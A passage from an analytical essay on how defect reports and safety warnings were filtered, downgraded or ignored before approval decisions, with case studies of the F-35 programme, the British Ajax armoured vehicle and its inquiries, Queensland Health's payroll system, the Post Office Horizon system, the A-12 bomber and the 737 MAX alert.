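Congress had even less opportunity to judge. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* says that staff for some members of the armed services committees had still not seen any version of the test report in October 2024. The overall conclusions were blacked out in the copy POGO obtained, but the finding that the gun couldn't hit its targets was still legible. The test office had also begun to withhold parts of its annual reports from the public. Defense News' *Full weapons tester report highlights F-35 availability, software problems* (2022) describes how the office kept details of its 2021 findings in a "controlled" edition, which was unclassified but not for the public, until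 POGO posted it online.

The test office takes its reliability figures from data that the programme office reports. The programme planned to release a new software version every six months, which gave testers only seven days after the last flight to recommend for or against production. DOT&E (2021) told Congress that the first version of each release was often deficient, and that the extra development work then used up time for operational testing. The short reporting period therefore left less time to find defects, whatever its effect on people's willingness to report them.

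Some defects never reach the register. Pilots sometimes have to restart the F-35's combat systems in flight, which could be disastrous in a fight. Service policy relies on the maintenance computer to log these restarts automatically, but the computer can't do so. Pilots can enter them by hand, but this is cumbersome and they rarely do. Only special tools used by the contractor's engineers can identify the restarts. The reliability figures can therefore look too good even if nobody hides anything.

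### Figures from 2025 and 2026

DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the test office's latest annual report, covers the year to September 2025 and gives no total for open deficiencies. It mentions 17 new deficiency reports on one software version, six of them (35 percent) in Category 1. In February 2023, less than 1 percent of all open deficiencies were in Category 1. The difference may arise because operational testers find an unusually large share of serious flaws, or because serious reports leave Category 1 quickly. In the second case, only the reports' individual histories could show whether the flaws were repaired or the reports downgraded.

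In 2025 GAO reported on a different list, the aircraft's major variances, which are important departures from what the contract specifies. It found that Lockheed Martin had delivered every batch of aircraft with them. The Edge Singapore reported that 475 of 830 such variances were still open that March, some after 15 years. The figure of 830 is close to the 831 open deficiencies of 2023 only by coincidence. Programme officials told GAO that the variances were low risk and that there were plans to close them all, but they could not supply supporting data, so GAO could not check whether they were right.

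GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (June 2026) reported that the share of time that F-35s could fly all their missions fell from 38 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 25 percent in 2025. It also examined the readiness fees Lockheed Martin earned between 2020 and 2023. In 19 of 39 periods, the company and the programme office had adjusted the recorded rate upward, according to Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). They cited delays that the company had not caused, which can be a fair reason to adjust a payment. GAO estimated that the company would have earned about half as much under the unadjusted rates, which were still on file. A defect register that keeps the tester's first category beside the current one can likewise let reviewers check the effect of later changes.

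Another annual US report covers the F-35's production and modernisation. The Pentagon blocked publication of the 2026 edition, the first time in two decades it had done so, according to *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026). Britain also flies the F-35, but its government has not seen the report.

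## Inquiries into the Ajax armoured vehicle

Official inquiries can look into what people believed when they signed, which the F-35 register doesn't record. Since 2021 the British government has ordered several inquiries into Ajax, the Army's new armoured vehicle. The later ones are especially useful because they examined a reporting failure that officials thought they had already corrected.

Ajax is a family of six tracked vehicles. One variant has a 40 mm cannon, and the others carry troops, commanders, engineers, or recovery and repair crews. The developer, General Dynamics Land Systems–UK, has a contract to build 589 of them. According to the National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022), the Ministry of Defence in 2014 set a target of July 2020 for initial operating capability (IOC), the point at which a first unit can use Ajax on operations. The programme missed that date and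 a later target of June 2021.

### A calculator instead of a sensor

The first reports of excessive noise and vibration reached the Ministry of Defence in December 2018, according to Janes, a publisher of defence news. That month the Army issued a safety notice that restricted the vehicle's use because of vibration and acknowledged that the design would eventually have to change, but trials continued. David King, the ministry's director of health, safety and environmental protection, later investigated what had happened to the warnings and published his findings in the ministry's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021).

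One weakness lay in how the programme kept track of the crews' exposure. It used a calculator, which estimated how much noise and vibration each person received instead of measuring it. Any such estimate depends on the level that somebody has assumed for the vehicle. British law limits whole-body vibration at work to an average of 1.15 metres per second squared over an eight-hour day. If the vibration is steady at a level *a* for *T* hours, the daily figure is *a* × √(*T*/8), so the time a crew can spend in the vehicle falls with the square of the vibration. Some invented levels show how much a wrong assumption matters:

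| Vibration at the seat (m/s²) | Hours until the crew reaches the legal limit |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.6 |
| 1.25 | 6.8 |
| 1.5 | 4.7 |

If the calculator assumes a vibration level of 1.0 and the real level is 1.5, a crew could ride for ten hours believing it was within the limit, when it had passed the limit in under five. For noise, every extra 3 decibels halves the permitted time, so if the level is underestimated by 6 decibels, the true permitted time is a quarter of the calculated time.

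Everyone who passes on the calculator's estimate may be honest, and a sensor on the seat would be enough to correct them. Officials who keep trusting the estimate after crews have complained are harder to excuse, because the complaints are evidence that it is wrong.

Jeremy Quin, then the minister for defence procurement, summarised King's findings for Parliament in December 2021. He said that noise levels were "proven to be above the statutory limit" and that the ministry had failed to act when expert advisers and soldiers raised concerns. King also found that officials treated safety as less important than cost and time. King wrote that the Army did not believe it might be harming people, especially through vibration, because it tacitly expected soldiers to endure such things.

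The Army's attitude had some basis. Tracked vehicles are loud and uncomfortable, and if the crews of every model complain, one more complaint is weak evidence of a problem specific to Ajax. But that was a reason to measure the vibration, which would have shown whether Ajax was worse than the others.

The mum effect can't explain much of this, because soldiers and experts did pass on the bad news. It looks more like the "deaf effect", the failure to act on a warning. Encouraging staff to speak up would have done little, because the organisation already had the warnings.

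### An even chance becomes a deadline

In October 2020 the ministry's most senior civil servant, Sir Stephen Lovegrove, told the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that IOC would slip to June 2021. Lovegrove (2020) also reported in *Armoured Cavalry Accounting Officer Assesment* that the ministry had approved the original date, 31 July 2020, as the one it had a 50 percent chance of meeting. The date it had a 90 percent chance of meeting was 31 December 2022, 29 months later.

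The barrister Clive Sheldon found that people in the programme nevertheless came to treat the 2020 date as "immovable". The defence secretary had asked him in May 2022 to examine how information moved through the ministry, and his *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (2023) did not examine the engineering. *UK MoD publishes lessons learned from Ajax programme* (European Security & Defence, 2023) reported that he found "systemic and institutional" failures, including friction between the defence bodies involved.

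Senior officials and ministers were surprised to learn in late 2020 and early 2021 how much trouble the programme was in, about two years after the first warnings. Sheldon's explanation, as reported by Civil Service World, was that people on the "shopfloor" often understood the problems better than their seniors, but senior officials dismissed them too easily. Problems therefore reached senior levels only when somebody had the initiative and courage to go outside the chain of command. When an organisation relies on this, the problems it hears about depend on which staff are brave enough to report them.

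The developer had its own reasons to continue production. The National Audit Office found that by December 2021 the ministry had paid General Dynamics about £3.2 billion and received 26 vehicles. In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), an MP read out an official assessment that the contract had rewarded production milestones, so the company kept building vehicles while technical problems remained unresolved. In *AJAX*, a submission to MPs, General Dynamics Land Systems–UK says it is confident that it could take any action the concerns required.

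The ministry was poorly placed to judge such claims. RUSI (2022), a defence research institute, argued that government and industry had both lost their expertise because of more than 15 years of abandoned armoured vehicle projects. A government without its own experts has to rely on what companies say they can do for a given price. An approver who can't assess a developer's answer gains little from asking for it, however candid the answer is.

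Ministers responded to the first crisis by involving themselves more directly in the decision. In a December 2021 statement reproduced by UK Defence Journal, Quin said he had insisted that ministers be involved in any declaration of IOC. In June 2023, Cartlidge, the procurement minister, told Parliament that transparency had since improved, and pointed to the detailed updates ministers now received from the SRO, the official personally answerable for the programme (*Ministerial statement on Ajax Lessons Learned Review*). Both measures were in place when Ajax next came up for approval.

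### The sign-off in 2025

The programme's new schedule called for IOC between July and December 2025. The approval took three and a half months and passed through several hands:

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | The programme meets all the criteria for IOC | – |
| 15 September | The Army declares IOC after a review | 54 |
| 4 November | The minister asks five senior people about safety | 50 |
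| 5 November | The minister announces IOC | 1 |
| 22 November | Soldiers on an exercise fall ill | 17 |

The first two dates come from *General Dynamics*, a parliamentary answer by Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry (Pollard, 2026). The answer does not list the criteria. A programme can meet every criterion and still be in poor condition if the criteria count deliveries and trained crews but require little reliability. Approvers therefore need to know what a milestone tests as well as whether the programme has passed it.

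Pollard sought assurances about safety beyond the Army's declaration. *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) reported that he asked five people for reassurance the day before the announcement: the SRO; the Commander of the Field Army; the Chief and Deputy Chief of the General Staff, who lead the Army; and the National Armaments Director, who oversees defence procurement. Pollard (2025) told Parliament that senior ministry staff had assured him in writing before IOC that the system was safe. If these were the same assurances, the five had about a day to give them.

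How much five assurances add to one depends on where each person got their information. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five people would overlook a serious problem with probability 0.3. If each examined separate evidence, all five would overlook it about once in 400 cases. If all five relied on the same briefing, and the briefing omitted the problem with probability 0.3, they would all be wrong in 30 percent of cases. A minister would learn more from asking each of them what evidence they had read, and what was the worst thing they knew about the vehicle, than from the number of assurances.

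The exercise, called Titan Storm, began on Salisbury Plain just over a week after the announcement and ran for eight days before the Army halted it. Some soldiers vomited after leaving their vehicles and others shook. They had reportedly been inside for 10 to 15 hours. Lisa West of UK Defence Journal noted reports from earlier in 2025 that Ajax was again causing hearing damage and vibration injuries, although officials had declared it safe.

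Sources disagree about how many soldiers fell ill. Four days after the exercise stopped, Pollard told Parliament that there were around 30. The ministry later put the number at 35. *Ajax nie był bezpieczny?*, from the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, reports that 25 of them had returned to duty by January, eight were still under observation, and two had symptoms unrelated to Ajax. Subtracting those two gives 33, the number used by Felstead and by an MP in Westminster Brief's *Ajax Initial Operating Capacity*. Probably 30 was an early estimate, 35 was a count of everyone with symptoms, and 33 was a count of those whose symptoms might have come from the vehicle.

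### What the minister's papers left out

Parliament questioned Pollard about Ajax on 8 December (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also commissioned people from outside the programme to review the quality of the advice that ministers and senior leaders had received. They finished the review in January 2026.

The reviewers found that official papers had called Ajax "demonstrably safe" without reflecting the full extent of its known "aggregated safety risk". UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures* reported that the gaps particularly concerned vibration injuries and the programme's history. Pollard said this incomplete advice had contributed directly to the decision to declare initial operating capability. Civil Service World's *‘Angry is an understatement’* quoted him as saying the senior responsible owner was "no longer in that role".

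Aggregated risk is the total risk from many separate hazards, and a report can easily omit it while describing each hazard correctly. Suppose a vehicle has 12 faults, each with a 1 percent chance of hurting somebody during an exercise (these numbers are again invented). An engineer could fairly rate each fault as low risk. But if the faults act independently, the chance that at least one hurts somebody is 11 percent for a single vehicle and 91 percent for a group of 20. The minister needs the 91 percent figure, but nobody has to calculate it unless the report has a line for it.

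Real faults often affect one another, which makes their combined risk harder to calculate. A slack track, for instance, might worsen the effects of a poorly fitted seat. This makes it more important for one person to be responsible for assessing the combined risk and to have access to all the incident reports.

Pollard first said he had paused the declaration of IOC, and the ministry withdrew the status in early 2026, according to UK Defence Journal's *Fate of troubled Ajax vehicle to be announced after Easter*. After a soldier reported symptoms during trials in December, the ministry stopped those too. Pollard moved oversight of the programme to the National Armaments Director, one of the five people he had asked for reassurance in November. The director may have known no more than the minister did at the time, and the new arrangement will help only if the director's office gets better information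 than it had then.

### The case that Ajax was safe

Investigators who looked at the vehicle itself reached more favourable conclusions. Pollard (2026) told Parliament in April that the Army's safety investigation team had traced the soldiers' symptoms to a combination of factors rather than a single cause, and that the crews' exposure to noise and vibration had been below legal limits. A separate expert panel judged Ajax safe when used within its operating parameters, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament.

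If these measurements are right, Ajax was no longer breaking the noise limit as it had before 2021, and the people who called it safe in November 2025 may have had good grounds. That would mean either that some of the work on the vehicle succeeded or that the earlier conditions differed from those on Titan Storm.

Measurements within legal limits don't show that the soldiers should have felt well. A legal limit for vibration is an average over a working day, and somebody who spends 15 hours in a cramped vehicle can become sick from some combination of motion, heat, fumes, tiredness and noise without exceeding any one limit. The results also depend heavily on which vehicles the investigators measured and when, because a vehicle's condition changes as it crosses rough ground.

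Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly, a senior official in the ministry's procurement body, made this last point when MPs questioned her in March. According to Forces News, she explained that track tension changes during cross-country travel and that the exercise had been very long. She denied any "wilful ignorance" and said that, now the ministry knew about the problem, it could tell soldiers what to check each time they stopped. Shephard Media's *UK MoD clears British Army’s Ajax* summarised the ministry's position as an all-clear for the vehicle "when maintained and operated as designed".

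That condition, like the wheel chocks on the army truck, depends on what the crew does after several nights in the field. The crews apparently had not been told to make the check, since Reilly described the instruction as something the ministry could now give them. It is hard to blame them for skipping it. The ministry has since budgeted for an automatic track tensioner. If the tensioner passes its trials, the vehicle would depend less on the crew's attention.

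Even if Ajax turned out to be safe, that would not show that the minister got a full account of it or make incomplete advice adequate. Pollard might still have approved IOC if he had known about the earlier vibration injuries and read the measurements alongside them. He could then have attached conditions, such as a limit on hours in the vehicle, and the decision would have been a proper risk acceptance.

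### The Simcock review

The fullest account of the 2025 failure is *The Second Armoured Cavalry Programme Lessons Learnt Review*, which the government published on 30 November 2026. Jonathan Simcock, an engineer who used to run the government's Infrastructure and Projects Authority, wrote it. Felstead writes that the ministry commissioned the review in November 2025, but Pollard told Parliament it was commissioned in April 2026. Pollard asked Simcock to evaluate the four earlier reviews of the Titan Storm incident.

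Simcock concluded that when the government announced IOC, the quality of the vehicles was "well short of what would have been required" for real operations. They had many design and construction faults, which made them unreliable and hard to operate, maintain or train on. Pollard accepted that the declaration had come too early. The vehicles had passed all their IOC criteria in July even though, by his own account, their reliability and quality were well below requirements.

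Simcock wrote that he made this judgement "with hindsight", which matters because after an accident, the warnings that came true are easy to pick out from the many that didn't. Governments also rarely order inquiries into approvals that turned out well, so nobody knows how many successful programmes had similar complaints in their files. But faults that made a vehicle impractical to train on must have been fairly obvious to the people training on it. The minister learned of the consequences after only eight days of heavy use, so an exercise of that length before the announcement would have been an easy test to run.

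Nation.Cymru's *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* quotes Simcock calling the safety culture "outdated and immature". Leaders often disregarded concerns staff raised and managed information poorly. Some soldiers who tested Ajax thought the programme had used them as "human 'crash test dummies'". Lieutenant General Zac Stenning, the Commander Land Forces, accepted that the Army "did not listen well enough".

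Simcock called the culture behind this "toxic positivity". Yeni Akit's *Altay Tankı gümbür gümbür gelirken ünlü tank projesinde kriz patladı*, a Turkish newspaper article, explains the term as a tendency to ignore, suppress or reject negative evidence. A manager who ignores a complaint may never have formed a view of it, while one who rejects it has considered it and disagrees. Only suppression is clearly misreporting, since a manager who suppresses a complaint may well believe it.

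Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). He blamed optimism bias, poor communication, and failures in listening and assurance. Planners generally use "optimism bias" to mean sincere overconfidence, so on Simcock's account the leaders mostly believed what they told ministers.

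This and the January finding that the minister's papers left out known risks can both be true if different people knew different things. A trials officer might know of two crew members with ringing ears, and a maintenance team might know that tracks work loose, while the official drafting the submission knows only that each issue has an owner and a plan. That official could write "demonstrably safe" in good faith, unaware of the risks recorded elsewhere in the organisation's files.

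Simcock's finding isn't conclusive. An inquiry can detect private doubts only if somebody wrote them down or admits to them later, and an organisation that manages information poorly keeps fewer records. People may also avoid learning the details of a problem so that they can honestly keep giving reassurance, and an inquiry that looks for knowing concealment would clear them.

In Felstead's summary, the five assurances of November 2025 were false because they led Pollard to think that the safety problems were in the past. It matters which of the five people who gave them had seen the incident reports. If only the SRO had, the other four added only their seniority to the SRO's word. If several had, and all judged the risk tolerable, the problem was their judgement, which a better flow of information wouldn't have fixed.

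Newsbomb's *Τι αποκαλύπτει νέα έκθεση-κόλαφος για τα βρετανικά τεθωρακισμένα οχήματα Ajax*, a Greek news article, reports that Simcock found the declaration went ahead without the approval of the commander of land forces, who had told the ministry and the Army that Ajax wasn't ready. This would be important if true, particularly if that commander is the same officer as the Commander of the Field Army, whom Pollard had asked for reassurance. But the claim needs confirmation, because the article also accuses the ministry of hiding the truth and then reports that Simcock found no evidence of deliberate deception.

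Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative shadow defence minister, blamed Pollard as well. He said the review made clear that Pollard had declined to meet the SRO for an in-person briefing before the declaration. As a political opponent, he had an interest in reading the review that way. But in a meeting Pollard could have asked follow-up questions and noticed if the SRO hesitated before answering, which a written assurance doesn't allow.

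Obese-Jecty attributed the failures to pressure to declare IOC before the system was ready. Pollard came close to agreeing when he promised that evidence, "rather than artificial timelines", would determine what happens next. Sheldon had found similar pressure around the 2020 date. However, the 2025 dates only partly support this explanation. The programme met its criteria in the first month of its six-month window, and the minister waited seven weeks after the Army's declaration, so nobody was rushing to meet the final deadline. The pressure may have come instead from years of public embarrassment, which made any further delay look like another failure.

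Simcock found it dispiriting that Sheldon had already described many of the shortcomings, even though the leadership had changed completely in between. He took this as a clear indication that the causes were cultural and systemic, rather than a few people's bad decisions or isolated weak processes.

This is a good argument against blaming individuals, since replacements should have done better if the first leaders had been unusually careless. It is less convincing as an argument that culture was the cause, because besides the culture, the new leaders inherited the same vehicle, the same manufacturer, a contract that had rewarded production, and a programme already years late. Competent and candid people might have behaved much as their predecessors did under those conditions.

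If the ministry's culture is to blame, warnings should also go unheeded on its other large programmes, including those with sensible contracts and generous schedules. If the incentives are to blame, Ajax should improve once they change, even if attitudes don't. Comparing several programmes could help to distinguish the two explanations. This would be worth doing before the ministry tries to change its culture, which would take years and be hard to measure.

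Simcock's conclusion also makes removing the SRO look like a weaker remedy, because a successor who receives the same filtered reports will probably pass on the same reassurance. Holding an official to account for incomplete advice may still be fair, and it gives the next SRO a reason to be thorough.

Simcock offered Ajax as a "cautionary tale" for other military projects instead of making recommendations. Sheldon had made 24 recommendations, and many of the problems returned within about two years, so Simcock had reason to doubt that another list would help. But nobody can audit whether the ministry has learned from a cautionary tale. An auditor could at least check the next submission against a recommendation such as "every submission on safety must list all injuries in the past year".

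### Reports every 30 days

The ministry has promised more candour and closer contact with the soldiers who use Ajax. It now also requires General Dynamics to send Pollard's office a status report every 30 days on the company's programme to improve the quality of the vehicles.

In 2025 the warnings had to pass through trials staff, programme managers and senior officers, any of whom could discount them. A report sent straight from the factory to the minister's office bypasses these people. It also puts the company on record, which makes it harder to claim ignorance later.

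But the ministry has already tried to fix the problem by sending more information to ministers. Quin's rule brought a minister into the IOC decision, the SRO updated ministers, and Pollard asked for and received written assurances. None of this gave Pollard the facts about vibration that he needed. The 30-day reports add another account from people with a stake in the outcome, this time the company that caused the faults. The company knows better than anyone what happens in its factory, but it has to rely on the Army to learn what happens to a vehicle after a week on Salisbury Plain.

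The interval is unlikely to make much difference by itself. In the earlier model of reporting periods, frequent reports encourage early admissions only when a late admission is clearly worse for the company than an early one. General Dynamics would need to lose something if it reported in March a fault that it had found in January. Thirty days is also long compared with the eight days of Titan Storm, so injuries and dangerous faults need a faster reporting route.

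The company's contract may therefore matter more than its reports. Along with the Simcock review, Pollard announced another £2.2 billion for Ajax, most of it for maintenance and support, bringing the programme's total cost to about £8.5 billion. He said the new support arrangements would reward reliability and quality instead of "simply spares on the shelf". If they do, General Dynamics will earn more by fixing a fault than by waiting for the Army to order a replacement part. But it could also earn more by recording fewer faults, so the Army should keep the reliability figures itself.

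The ministry has published no results from the reports, and their existence alone doesn't show that the new system works. A fair test would compare each report with the faults that crews and mechanics logged in the same 30 days. The system is working if serious faults reach the minister in the first report after a soldier records them. If they tend to appear two or three reports later, or only after the company has a repair to announce, Pollard will again be getting reassurance instead of prompt warnings.

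## Inquiries into two computer systems and two aircraft

In the Ajax case, the minister signed based on papers that left out known risks. Investigators have examined four other cases in which an approval or a public assurance went ahead, in a different way each time, even though people knew of a serious problem.

### Queensland Health's payroll system

In March 2010 Queensland Health, which ran the Australian state's public hospitals, moved about 78,000 staff to a new payroll system from IBM. Many then got the wrong pay or none at all. The state's inquiry, led by retired judge Richard Chesterman, traced much of the trouble to how managers had treated the test results (Chesterman, 2013, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry Report*).

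The project's test plan sorted defects into four grades. A Severity 1 defect was a "showstopper". Severity 2 defects were major faults, including those that made payroll results incorrect. Severity 3 defects were minor and had a workaround, and Severity 4 defects were cosmetic. Before launch the system had to pass user acceptance testing, in which people who know the work try out realistic cases, and it could leave that stage only when every Severity 1 and Severity 2 defect had a fix. Managers set such exit criteria early so that they don't have to decide which defects are tolerable when a deadline is close.

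Testers logged 2,422 defects over four phases. IBM objected that the raw count was misleading because some entries were duplicates or came from bad test data. Brett Cowan, who managed the last phase, thought about 20 percent of the entries were of this kind, and an IBM witness put the share at 24 percent for Severity 2 entries. Subtracting a quarter of the total leaves about 1,800 defects.

Under the original criteria the system could not have gone live in that state. The managers got round them in several steps:

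| Date | What the project's managers did |
|---|---|
| May 2009 | Began the third phase with numerous Severity 2 defects open, and agreed to drop the severity grades and ask only whether a problem had to be solved before launch |
| July 2009 | Moved a number of Severity 2 defects to Severity 3, days before a milestone that was supposed to allow none |
| September 2009 | Began the fourth phase with 11 Severity 2 defects open |
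| December 2009 | Replaced the exit criteria with "no Severity 1 defects" and a management plan for all the others |

The July step was a reclassification, like the F-35 downgrades. The officials who reported it gave no reason except that the parties had agreed. Chesterman asked one of them what had satisfied him that the changes were right, and the official said he had relied on the working group that made them. David Manfield, an expert witness, told the inquiry that changing a grade is generally acceptable if the team documents it well and the project's board considers it, though somebody still has to fix the defect.

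The December step went further. IBM had given notice that it could not meet the rule on Severity 2 defects by 18 December, partly because the two sides disagreed about how to classify them. A contract change then loosened the rule and declared that the system had passed. When a defect is downgraded, a careful reader of the defect register can at least see that its grade has changed. Here the defects kept their grade, so the register stayed accurate, but Severity 2 defects no longer stopped the system from passing.

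The new rule required a plan for each open defect, which could have been a reasonable way to accept the risk. But in January Janette Jones, who ran the payroll office, complained that colleagues were adding defects to the plan before anyone had analysed them. Her staff would have to carry out most of the workarounds. A February status report rated the process for managing these defects green, with a note that staff might not have time to do the work.

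Cowan finished his report on 27 January 2010, about five days after the project board had decided to let the system leave testing. He listed 26 known Severity 1 and Severity 2 defects and noted that testers had tried only about 60 percent of the pay scenarios. The untested 40 percent probably contained more defects. He told the board it could either delay the launch for a full system test or accept an unknown number of faults in live use. Manfield said he had never seen "such an unequivocal sign of distress in a project".

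Early on 14 March, the directorate, a group of project managers, advised the board that "predefined criteria have been met". The board approved the launch by telephone an hour after the directorate had met. The directorate did not mention in that sentence that the parties had rewritten a central criterion in December. The board's members knew this, so nobody had deceived them about it, but they treated a pass as reassurance even though they had weakened the test themselves.

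The head of the department, Michael Reid, knew less. In July 2009 a manager wrote a long memorandum, meant for the minister, about the project's problems. Reid's deputy, Michael Kalimnios, used it as a checklist when he spoke to Reid but did not give it to him. Reid recalled hearing about the problems only in broad terms. Chesterman found that even this should have led him to investigate.

The board had a serious reason to launch. The old system, LATTICE, no longer had its vendor's support, and if it collapsed nobody would get paid. Jones thought it could possibly have lasted another six months, but she expected a proper restart to take two years. Chesterman accepted that the risk of a collapse might have been high, but he criticised the board for never weighing it calmly against Cowan's warning and for not looking hard enough for other ways to keep LATTICE running. Manfield pointed out that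 nobody had estimated the risk remaining in the new system after all the workarounds, so the board had no estimate to weigh against its fear that LATTICE would collapse.

The first pay arrived ten days after launch, and a senior technology official considered it a success, although users had logged 151 incidents. That run did not include corrections to earlier pay periods. The serious failures were clear by the third run, and Reid ended the contracts of Kalimnios and Adrian Shea, the executive who chaired the board. In *Evidence of Testing*, Ross (2013) quoted Chesterman's estimate that the system would cost about A$1.2 billion over the following eight years. Ross, whose company had employed Cowan, welcomed the findings as vindication.

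### The Post Office's Horizon system

Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system for branch accounts developed by the Fujitsu company ICL Pathway, in about September 1999. Bugs in Horizon sometimes made a branch's accounts show a loss or gain that did not exist. Branch managers, known as postmasters, had to cover any loss, so a false one could ruin them.

Under a procedure in the contract, observers recorded such faults during trials as "acceptance incidents", which could stop the Post Office accepting the system. One form in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Collection of Acceptance Incident Forms for various incidents* (1999) describes a fault from 5 April 1999 in which a branch's total receipts did not equal its total payments. Staff first blamed the move from the old system, but then reproduced the fault in accounts from a later week, which showed that it would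 not disappear once every branch had moved. Postmasters in the trials warned that "a tragedy was not far away", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office and subpostmaster federation given huge red flag over Horizon problems*.

The procedure worked at first. On 20 August 1999 the Post Office and ICL Pathway agreed that Horizon had not achieved acceptance. But their agreement, set out in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Bundle of documents relating to second supplement agreement*, also narrowed the next test. ICL Pathway had to resubmit only certain parts of the system, and only certain faults could count as incidents. The parties aimed for acceptance by 24 September. In accounting software, a repair to one function can easily disturb another, so a narrow retest may miss faults that the repair causes. Some incidents were still open when the parties signed a second agreement.

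One of them, number 376, concerned data integrity, meaning whether the accounts Horizon produced matched what had happened in the branch. Errors of this kind later put postmasters in court. The inquiry's computing expert, Charles Cipione, read the surviving papers and could not work out why the parties had closed the incident. He told the inquiry that it was "closed without commentary on whether it was fixed and perfect", Computer Weekly reported. The engineers may have had good evidence for closing it, but nobody can check that now.

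After the launch, Fujitsu's support engineers recorded faults in an internal Known Error Log, with notes on how to recognise and handle them. Mr Justice Fraser examined the log in his 2019 judgment on Horizon, in a case brought by about 555 claimants against the Post Office. An entry in the log gave a postmaster grounds to ask whether a bug had caused a branch's loss, though it didn't prove that one had. It also contradicted any claim that Horizon's figures were always right. But postmasters could not search the log, and the Post Office resisted handing it over even during the case.

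Fraser's judgment also covered a 2010 bug that made receipts and payments differ in about 60 branches. Notes of a meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff listed the risks if the bug became widely known, including loss of confidence in Horizon and effects on ongoing court cases. The notes are unusually direct evidence of motive because they show that the people at the meeting knew about the bug, understood who would want to know, and discussed the risks of telling them.

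The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's latest published findings are in *Introduction* (July 2025), the first volume of its final report. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concludes that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false data. He finds that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, also knew or should have known, and that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". In every prosecution that relied on Horizon, he writes, prosecutors asserted or implied that the data was wholly reliable. The Post Office made the same claim when it demanded money from postmasters. The result was many hundreds of wrongful convictions, and many thousands of people held liable for losses that never occurred.

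The phrase "knew or should have known" covers honest error as well as misreporting. Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report* describes an internal review that relied on other people's assurances. The executive asked the IT team and Fujitsu's staff whether Horizon was reliable, they told him it was, and he did not investigate the alleged faults. His report, like the five assurances about Ajax, added an endorsement but little evidence.

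The first volume deals mainly with the harm to postmasters and their compensation. Williams has not yet published his detailed findings on the 1999 acceptance and on who knew what. In July 2026 he said he was "still some months away" from the final report (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*). The police were waiting for that report before setting out a timetable for their own investigation.

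### The Navy's A-12

The A-12 was a stealth bomber that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing for the US Navy in the late 1980s. Its problems were cost and delay, not safety, so the case shows how an organisation handles an unwelcome forecast. The contract required the companies to bear any costs above a set ceiling.

In April 1990 the work was 37 percent complete and $459 million over budget. The contractors forecast a final overrun of $354 million, so they expected to make up $105 million on the remaining 63 percent. If the overrun had instead grown in proportion to the work, it would have reached about $1.2 billion. Contracts that have run over budget by that stage very rarely recover, so experience supported the higher figure.

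Wayne Abba was then an analyst in the Pentagon office that checked such forecasts. His account, *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026), draws on the Navy's own inquiry. The office normally reviewed every large contract, but its analysts could not see the A-12 data until 26 March 1990 because the program was so secret. One of them read the figures and told the head of the office, Gary Christle, that the contract was a disaster. Christle checked and reported that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion.

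John Betti, the Pentagon's head of procurement, heard the warning on 4 April and then telephoned the two companies. General Dynamics predicted an overrun of $100–300 million, which it said the companies could absorb, and McDonnell Douglas predicted none. On 17 April Betti told the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, that the A-12 had a cost risk and a tight schedule but no specific problem. According to GAO, Cheney told Congress on 26 April that the aircraft would fly by early 1991 and that development would stay within the ceiling. On 1 June the companies admitted that the first flight would be significantly late, that they could not absorb the overrun and that the aircraft would miss some of its specifications.

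Sources disagree about whether Cheney heard the billion-dollar figure. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that it never reached him. Abba writes that one of Betti's officials mentioned it in a briefing to Cheney on 5 April, though Betti later said they had not discussed it in detail. Both accounts may be nearly right, since a number mentioned once, without support from the senior people in the room, is easy to miss.

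Betti's choice was also more reasonable than it now looks. He thought Christle very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12, and the people with years of experience of the aircraft all disagreed with Christle. But those people had the most to lose from a bad forecast. Even without knowledge of stealth technology, Betti could have asked both sides to explain the $105 million recovery. The Pentagon's inspector general criticised him for failing to reconcile the two estimates, and Betti resigned in December 1990.

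Chester Paul Beach, the Navy lawyer who led the Navy's inquiry, found that the contractors' cost-tracking systems were excellent and that analysts had correctly read and reported the trends, but that managers had not relied on their reports. According to Abba, one admiral suppressed bad cost figures so that they would not distract a senior official from approving the next stage. The Los Angeles Times reported that Beach also partly blamed the companies' top executives for pressing project managers to be constantly upbeat. The Navy forced one admiral to retire and reassigned another admiral and the programme manager.

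Abba worked for Christle, admired him, and thought Betti had suffered unfairly, so he is not a neutral witness. But his account of the dates and the dispute fits the other sources, and the contractors confirmed in June that his office had been right about the direction. The inquiry's recommendations included a positive incentive for programme managers to present the full range of risks. Economists later reached much the same conclusion with the model in which an employer pays a manager for a warning.

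### A cockpit alert on the 737 MAX

An aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing designed the 737 MAX to show pilots an alert when its two sensors disagreed. The alert was supposed to be standard, but the display software activated it only if the airline had bought an optional gauge, so it did not work on about four fifths of the aircraft.

Boeing said in a May 2019 statement that its engineers found the error in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It said that company experts reviewed the problem and concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety and that the repair could wait for the next planned update of the display software. According to Boeing, its senior leaders took no part in the review. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that the company had scheduled this update for 2020. In the meantime,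 Boeing kept delivering the aircraft with manuals that still described the alert, and it did not tell the airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, about the error.

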